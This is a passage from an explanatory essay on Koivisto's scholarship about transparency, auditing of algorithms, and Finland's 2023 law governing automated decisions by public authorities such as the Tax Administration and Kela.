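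According to Koivisto, this threatens democracy because transparency only serves the common good if people share an understanding of reality. Two citizens can argue about the housing figures if both have seen the same ones, but if each has seen a different version and believes it to be true, each will conclude that the other is mistaken. Koivisto cites a 2019 canvass of 979 technology experts and other respondents by the Pew Research Center and Elon University. About 49% expected the use of technology to mostly weaken democracy over the coming decade, 33% expected it to mostly strengthen democracy, and 18% expected no significant change.

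These are fairly divided opinions about the future. Koivisto doesn't measure how far people's online realities diverge, so the claim that they no longer share facts remains a plausible fear. In places Koivisto is more careful, writing that the link between truth and transparency "may be unraveling". The essay also includes a case where tailoring information seemed to help. During the pandemic, the Finnish government asked social media influencers to pass on its instructions to people who didn't follow the official news. Koivisto sees the appeal of this but contrasts it with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which similar techniques were used for political manipulation.

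Koivisto doubts that law can do much about this. The Council of Europe warned in 2019 that personalised persuasion could affect people's ability to form their own opinions, but it is difficult to protect that ability with legal rules, since people always interpret what they see. Organisations will also continue to disclose what they choose. *The Transparency Paradox* has a section on algorithmic transparency, and Koivisto returned to the subject for a wider readership in *Transparency goes digital in the EU* (2023), whose subtitle is a question about what transparency is good for. A December 2025 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog gives the scepticism some support. It found that the transparency promised by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was not living up to expectations. However, it recommended improving the platforms' reports, which assumes that better disclosure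 is still worth having.

### What an auditor can find

An auditor can find a mistake in a system without seeing all of it. Suppose the city's auditor submits pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the address, and the model refuses more of those from one district. The auditor then knows that the address affects the model's decisions, however carefully the city manages its image.

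Busuioc, Curtin and Almada base their case for disclosure on this kind of scrutiny. They adopt Koivisto's description of transparency as a promise of unmediated visibility and share the suspicion of explanations, but they conclude that transparency needs to be reclaimed. They distinguish a "logic of disclosure", in which outsiders get the documents, data or code, from a "logic of communication", in which the holder of a secret tells a story about it. Even if ordinary citizens can't understand the disclosed material, journalists, researchers, courts and regulators can act as "fire alarms" on their behalf.

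Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims challenged the system, they learned that even officials couldn't access the algorithm's inputs. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported on how the tax office had processed applicants' nationality, and a parliamentary committee reported on the affair as a whole. The reports came too late for many families, but the two bodies could establish facts that individual applicants couldn't.

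American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica flagged it for racial bias, and journalists and computer scientists tried to reconstruct how it worked. Because its developer kept the model secret, one conclusion was that it "may still be biased, but we can't tell".

Busuioc and colleagues also deny that authorities must accept black boxes. They cite research finding that transparent models in criminal justice are no less accurate than opaque ones. Public authorities could buy or build such models and refuse to do business with suppliers who insist on secrecy. This is a serious difficulty for the argument in *Thinking inside the box*, because it means that the black box problem sometimes results from what authorities choose to buy.

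Koivisto has a good answer to part of this. An auditor's findings reach the public as a report, which the applicant still has to take on trust. The auditor may also depend on the company for information. Busuioc and colleagues themselves complained that the EU's draft AI Act left regulators relying heavily on providers to report their own failures. In *The Digital Rear Window*, Koivisto follows the philosopher Byung-Chul Han in treating trust and transparency as opposites, because people who can see for themselves have no need to trust. On that view, relying on auditors means people have to trust again, and the original promise of transparency is lost.

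But Koivisto's own words are compatible with a more modest kind of transparency. In the introduction to the special issue, which Busuioc and colleagues quote, Koivisto writes that an object loses immediacy the more it is mediated. If mediation comes in degrees, raw data can be more reliable than a press release even though neither is perfectly transparent. The performativity argument shows that disclosure is never neutral, but an auditor can accept this and still use disclosed information to find errors.

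The truth-legitimacy trade-off also doesn't count against auditing. If the auditor proves that the city's model discriminates, people will think less of the model, as Koivisto would predict. That is a good result, because they had no reason to accept the model. Transparency can get a system changed or withdrawn even when it fails to make the system legitimate.

Work from 2025 has moved in this direction. In *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, Söderlund (2025) compared three EU laws and concluded that transparency towards individuals remains relevant but that enforcement depends on transparency towards oversight bodies. These bodies now have considerable powers to get information, but Söderlund questions whether they will have the money, commitment and independence from political and industry pressure to use them. Smith is more critical, arguing that explaining to one person why an algorithm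 refused them a benefit reveals little about biased data or the supplier's commercial interests, and that responsibility may be scattered among so many organisations that nobody can be held to account. Smith doesn't reject transparency, but wants citizens to have a say in how authorities introduce automated systems, and wants meaningful public monitoring.

Giving citizens that say would address an objection that an audit can't. Even if the auditor finds the city's model accurate, lawful and free of discrimination, an applicant may still object to having a machine decide the case at all. More information about the model won't answer that objection, and Koivisto's doubt about transparency as a source of legitimacy is most persuasive here.

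## What has Koivisto argued about automated decisions by Finnish authorities?

The Finnish Tax Administration and Kela, the national benefits agency, both issued automated decisions before any general law allowed it and before lawyers began to ask whether computers should decide cases. The legal scholar Markku Suksi describes some of the Tax Administration's errors. It charged one taxpayer a tax he had already paid, and cancelled the charge only after he asked for a correction. It also sent 11,000 farmers and other primary producers automated letters with groundless demands.

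Even an error-free system would have had a legal problem. The principle of legality in the Finnish constitution requires every exercise of public power to have a basis in law and all public activity to observe the law strictly. In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman held that the Tax Administration's procedure did not meet the constitution's requirements, and the Chancellor of Justice reached a similar view of Kela's procedure. According to a Finnish parliamentary committee report, both found that the procedures lacked the necessary legal basis.

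In the June 2024 talk at the University of Oslo, Koivisto asked why the missing law had not become a problem earlier, since authorities had used computers for decades. In a chapter on Finland for TemaNord (2024), a Nordic Council of Ministers report series, Koivisto, Sofia Heikkonen and Riikka Koulu point to the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, but national law can authorise such decisions if it also protects the people concerned. Before the GDPR, the three argue, the dominant view in Finland was that these systems were unproblematic tools for organising office work. The GDPR turned automated decisions into a legal category, and Finland then needed a law for a practice its authorities had long followed.

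### Good administration as a matter of design

Koulu and Koivisto published their 2020 article on how to digitalise good administration while the government was preparing that law. They argue that digitalisation can challenge the doctrines underlying administrative law, but also gives scholars an occasion to examine them critically. In *How to Digitalise Good Administration?*, an English summary of the article, Koivisto and Koulu (2020) ask what happens when legal certainty and the principles of administrative law become matters of legal and technical design. They want regulation to make people's rights more effective as well as prevent harm. The article is mainly a research agenda. They made their practical proposals in a statement to the Ministry of Justice the same year.

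The ministry had asked for comments on a memorandum about the need for a general law. The memorandum, *Arviomuistio hallinnon automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvistä yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeista* (Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen, 2020), assessed what the constitution and EU data protection law required. Koivisto and Koulu replied on 27 August 2020 in a statement filed under the name of their university, Helsingin yliopisto (2020).

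Koivisto and Koulu agreed that Finland needed a general law and that it should start from basic rights. Finnish administrative law had no definition of an automated decision, and its existing rules were implicitly based on a human doing the work. They disliked the memorandum's distinction between "assisted" and "independent" automated decisions because it suggests that the machine itself decides. In their view, every automated decision can be traced to people in the authority who designed the system and chose to use it.

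The memorandum proposed automating only cases in which the law leaves officials no discretion to choose between lawful outcomes. Koivisto and Koulu thought this restriction was justified for the time being but doubted that authorities could separate such cases clearly in advance. Discretion often shows only in the open wording of a provision and is hard to rule out for a whole type of case without looking at individual ones.

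Koivisto and Koulu were more critical of the proposal to allow rule-based systems and exclude those that learn from data. Complex systems often combine the two methods, and in the 1980s people called rule-based systems artificial intelligence too. Simple rules can also interact in unforeseen ways. They asked whether an authority could use data mining to find a rule if an official then approved it, and what legal interest the distinction was meant to protect.

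### Liability, openness and the right to be heard

Finnish officials are personally liable, under criminal and tort law, for wrongs they commit in office. An earlier immigration bill would have made the head of the agency liable for its automated decisions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected that this was artificial and that the causal link was too loose. In their joint statement, Koivisto and Koulu agreed and wanted liability placed as close as possible to the people who use or supervise the system. It could be tied to specific duties such as procurement and testing. They argued that officials may have less reason to avoid mistakes if no particular official is liable.

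An official needs a real chance to influence the decisions. People tend to trust computers, which makes officials more likely to merely approve what the computer has produced. Koivisto and Koulu admitted that moving liability closer to the user might be slightly cosmetic, and asked whether Finland should amend the section of its constitution on official liability. They were right to ask, because personal fault is hard to find when a program applies one faulty rule to thousands of people.

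They recommended that authorities publish both the decision rules and a plain-language description of them. A description alone could hide gaps or mistakes in the rules, which would leave only the appearance of democratic oversight. They also wanted authorities to own their source code, free of trade secrets. This is a fairly conventional call for disclosure from a critic of transparency, but it fits Koivisto's view that explanations should not replace access. Rules that an official has written are also much easier to read than the inside of a neural network.

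Koivisto and Koulu argued that a description of the rules would not give people the reasons for the decisions they receive. They compared it to citing the sections of a statute without mentioning the facts of the case or how the authority applied those sections to them.

A web form can undermine the right to be heard if it makes applicants choose from a drop-down menu instead of writing in an open text field, because they may have no way to mention the circumstance that matters. Koivisto and Koulu therefore wanted cases that require a hearing to stay outside automation, and wanted designers to test systems with different groups of users. They also warned that if computers only grant applications and people handle all the refusals, nobody will appeal against an automated decision, and the courts will never get to rule on whether the safeguards are good enough.

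Even so, they did not oppose automation. They wrote that it could remove human errors and make decisions more predictable, and asked whether lawmakers might be holding computers to a higher standard than officials, whose private reasoning nobody can inspect.

### What the 2023 law allows

Parliament passed the legislation in February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May. The main provisions are in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), which added a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act. It covers decisions that close a case without a human being checking and approving them. An authority can make such a decision on these conditions:

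- The case contains nothing that calls for case-by-case discretion, or an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do.
- The decision follows "processing rules", which a human being has written in advance on the basis of the applicable law.
- The person concerned can ask the authority to correct any part of the decision, free of charge. This condition falls away if the decision grants a request that concerns nobody else.
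- The person learns that the decision was automated and where to find the authority's decision to start using the system.

If a person requests correction of an automated decision, a human at the authority must decide the request. However, unlike ordinary decisions, automated ones do not have to name someone who can give further information. Authorities that already used automated systems had 18 months to introduce the correction procedure and the notices.

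Much of this matches what Koivisto and Koulu had recommended. They had considered letting people get human handling at the start of the case, on a request for correction, or on appeal. They warned that an opt-out at the start could defeat the purpose of digitalisation, and parliament chose the correction stage. They had also supported assigning liability to particular duties, and parliament dealt with this in a new chapter of the Information Management Act, without changing the constitution.

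Parliament excluded learning systems by requiring rules written in advance by a human being, an approach Koivisto and Koulu had called too categorical. It partly accepted their position on openness. The new chapter directs people to the decision to deploy the system, so what they learn about the rules depends on what that decision contains.

Koivisto and Koulu had been undecided about whether authorities should have to make a formal deployment decision. Such a decision would inform the public and show who was responsible and from what date, but software changes constantly, and someone would have to determine when an update requires a new decision. They also asked what would happen to thousands of individual decisions if a court found the rules behind them unlawful. They thought the authority must correct all the affected decisions itself, but the new chapter leaves this question open.

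In their TemaNord chapter, Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu conclude that automated decision-making is possible "without sacrificing the integrity and identity of administrative law", and that the main disputes over whether and how to digitalise are mostly settled. They still see a tension in the emphasis on individual officials. Finland exempted its public authorities from GDPR fines and relied on personal liability instead. Critics consider personal liability excessive in some situations and think a fine on the whole authority would be more suitable.

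The chapter also uses Kaarlo Tuori's theory that law has several layers, with statutes and judgments on the surface and legal culture and deeper structures below. Automation disturbs the lower layers too, because they contain the assumption that a human decides, gives reasons and takes responsibility. The chapter's favourable verdict concerns whether the new rules fit into the legal system. There was no case law yet, so it offers little evidence of how they work for applicants.

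### Why legal language resists code

Koivisto returned to the problem of discretion in a *Lakimies* article and was less reassuring. In *Oikeuden kieli ja automaatio* ("The language of law and automation"), Koivisto (2024) asks whether legal language can be turned into code without losing something important. The article covers rule-based systems, not large language models, which can work with ordinary language directly.

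Koivisto contrasts two accounts of why legal language is vague. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that every legal rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything. He held that officials and judges need discretion in the penumbra. Members of Critical Legal Studies, an American movement strongest in the 1970s and 1980s, argued that the core is vague too, because law contains unresolved political conflicts and those who interpret it bring in their own values.

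If Hart is right, authorities can automate the clear cases at the core of a rule and leave the doubtful ones in its penumbra to people, as Finnish law more or less assumes. On the critical scholars' view, no cases are clear enough to automate safely, and a programmer who settles what a statute means also settles a political question. Koivisto observes that supporters of automation hardly ever discuss this more radical view.

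Some Nordic scholars have proposed writing statutes so that computers can apply them more easily. In 1977 the Norwegian scholar Jon Bing recommended "one concept, one word", meaning unambiguous terms with the same meaning throughout the legal system. Dag Wiese Schartum, also Norwegian, has discussed dividing vague terms into many precise ones. Their approach has a democratic advantage, because parliament makes the choices that would otherwise fall to system designers. Koivisto replies that vagueness is often deliberate. When parliament leaves a term open, it delegates power to the official who will see the case, and lawmakers have not properly considered what it means to pass that power on to a machine.

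### From "good cause" to a yes or no

One of the phrases Koivisto discusses, from Schartum's work, is "without good cause". Suppose a statute lets Kela reduce an allowance if the recipient misses a meeting without good cause. An official writes a processing rule in ordinary Finnish that reduces the allowance by a fifth if the recipient missed the meeting and had no good cause. A programmer then turns the rule into a test of two yes-or-no values. The computer can look up attendance in a register, but no register records whether the recipient had good cause for missing the meeting.

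According to Koivisto, Finland's solution is to let a person supply the missing value. An official reads the recipient's explanation and enters yes or no for "good cause", and the program then completes the decision. This is lawful under the 2023 act because a person has assessed the part that calls for discretion. But the program receives only the result of that judgement, and nobody has translated "good cause" itself into code. Schartum objects that separating out these judgements is expensive and slows everything down.

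Kela could instead replace the phrase with a list, such as illness, a funeral or a transport strike. But a recipient might miss the meeting because she was driving an injured neighbour to hospital. An official would probably accept this reason, but the program would reduce her allowance. If parliament left the phrase open so that officials could consider such cases, applying the list would not strictly follow the law. Whoever wrote the list would also have decided thousands of future cases at once.

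A learning system could infer from old files what officials have accepted as good cause. It would then treat past practice as a guide to what the law requires, even if that practice ought to change. Lawmakers rejected such systems because they couldn't be sure they would follow the law strictly. Koivisto presents this argument in 2024 without repeating the criticism in the 2020 statement, which suggests some change of mind, or at least of emphasis. But Koivisto adds that a law can be followed strictly only if it is precise, which "is often too much to ask".

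Even the word "minor" is hard to define, because the relevant age differs between child protection, health care, data protection, criminal liability and compulsory schooling. Officials often have to consider a child's level of development as well. This is a good argument against Bing's "one concept, one word" but a weaker one against automation, because a system that applies a single statute needs only that statute's age limit. Level of development is harder to automate, but the 2023 law already leaves such assessments to people.

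Koivisto doesn't rule out automation. The article finds that Finnish lawyers deal with vagueness mainly through the concept of discretion, and think vagueness makes automation harder but not impossible. When decisions are automated, some discretion moves to the people who write the processing rules, long before anyone applies. Officials who used to decide cases become managers of vagueness, who handle what the computer can't and explain its decisions to the people affected. Koivisto argues that legal scholarship doesn't yet have concepts for this role. The 2025 inaugural lecture and the 2026 Leiden lecture continued the argument.

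### The AI Act and the missing citizen

Koivisto also wrote *User Accounts* (2024) with Koulu and Stefan Larsson, an article about how technological concepts enter public law through the EU's AI Act. Koivisto refers to it when arguing that it matters whether the law describes a person as a subject of the administration, a customer or the end user of an automated process. The European Commission's original proposal for the Act used "user" for the organisation that operates an AI system. In the Kela example, the user would have been Kela, not the recipient of the allowance. The final Act uses "deployer" instead.

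When TemaNord published the chapter on Finland, it was not yet clear whether the Act would cover rule-based systems. Finland wanted them excluded, since it might otherwise have had to revise its new law. The final Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so most decisions under the 2023 law should fall outside it. Those decisions would then not be subject to the Act's human oversight requirement, and people would have to rely on the Finnish safeguards. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but some of its obligations still do not apply in late 2026.

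Koulu's project DARE (Digital Administration Redesigned for Everyone) dealt with how Finnish safeguards work in practice. It combined law, social science and computer science to study whether the authorities' user interfaces comply with the law. DARE is probably the Koulu-led project, dated September 2021 to May 2026, in which the University of Helsinki lists Koivisto as a participant, since the dates and mix of disciplines fit.

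The authorities' case for automation is strong, at least for taxation. The Finnish Ministry of Finance (Valtiovarainministeriö, 2022) argued that without automation, the authorities could not complete taxation and customs clearance on time unless they spent disproportionately more on staff. Most tax decisions are calculations from undisputed figures, so having officials make them one by one would be a poor use of public money. Computers also apply the same rule to everyone, which serves equality if the rule is right.

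Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko read all the statements submitted while the government was drafting the law, and found that the citizen's perspective was conspicuously absent. According to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, they also worry that the system relies on citizens to discover its mistakes. People can complain only if they understand a decision well enough to suspect it is wrong, and they tend to assume that computers are correct. This is a serious weakness in a law whose main remedy is a request for correction. A low number of requests could mean that the decisions are good, or that people don't know what to object to.

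A separate government bill to Eduskunta proposed exceptions for taxation that would allow the Tax Administration to decide some requests for correction automatically. Both the original decision and its review could then be automated, and a taxpayer might not reach a human being before an appeal.
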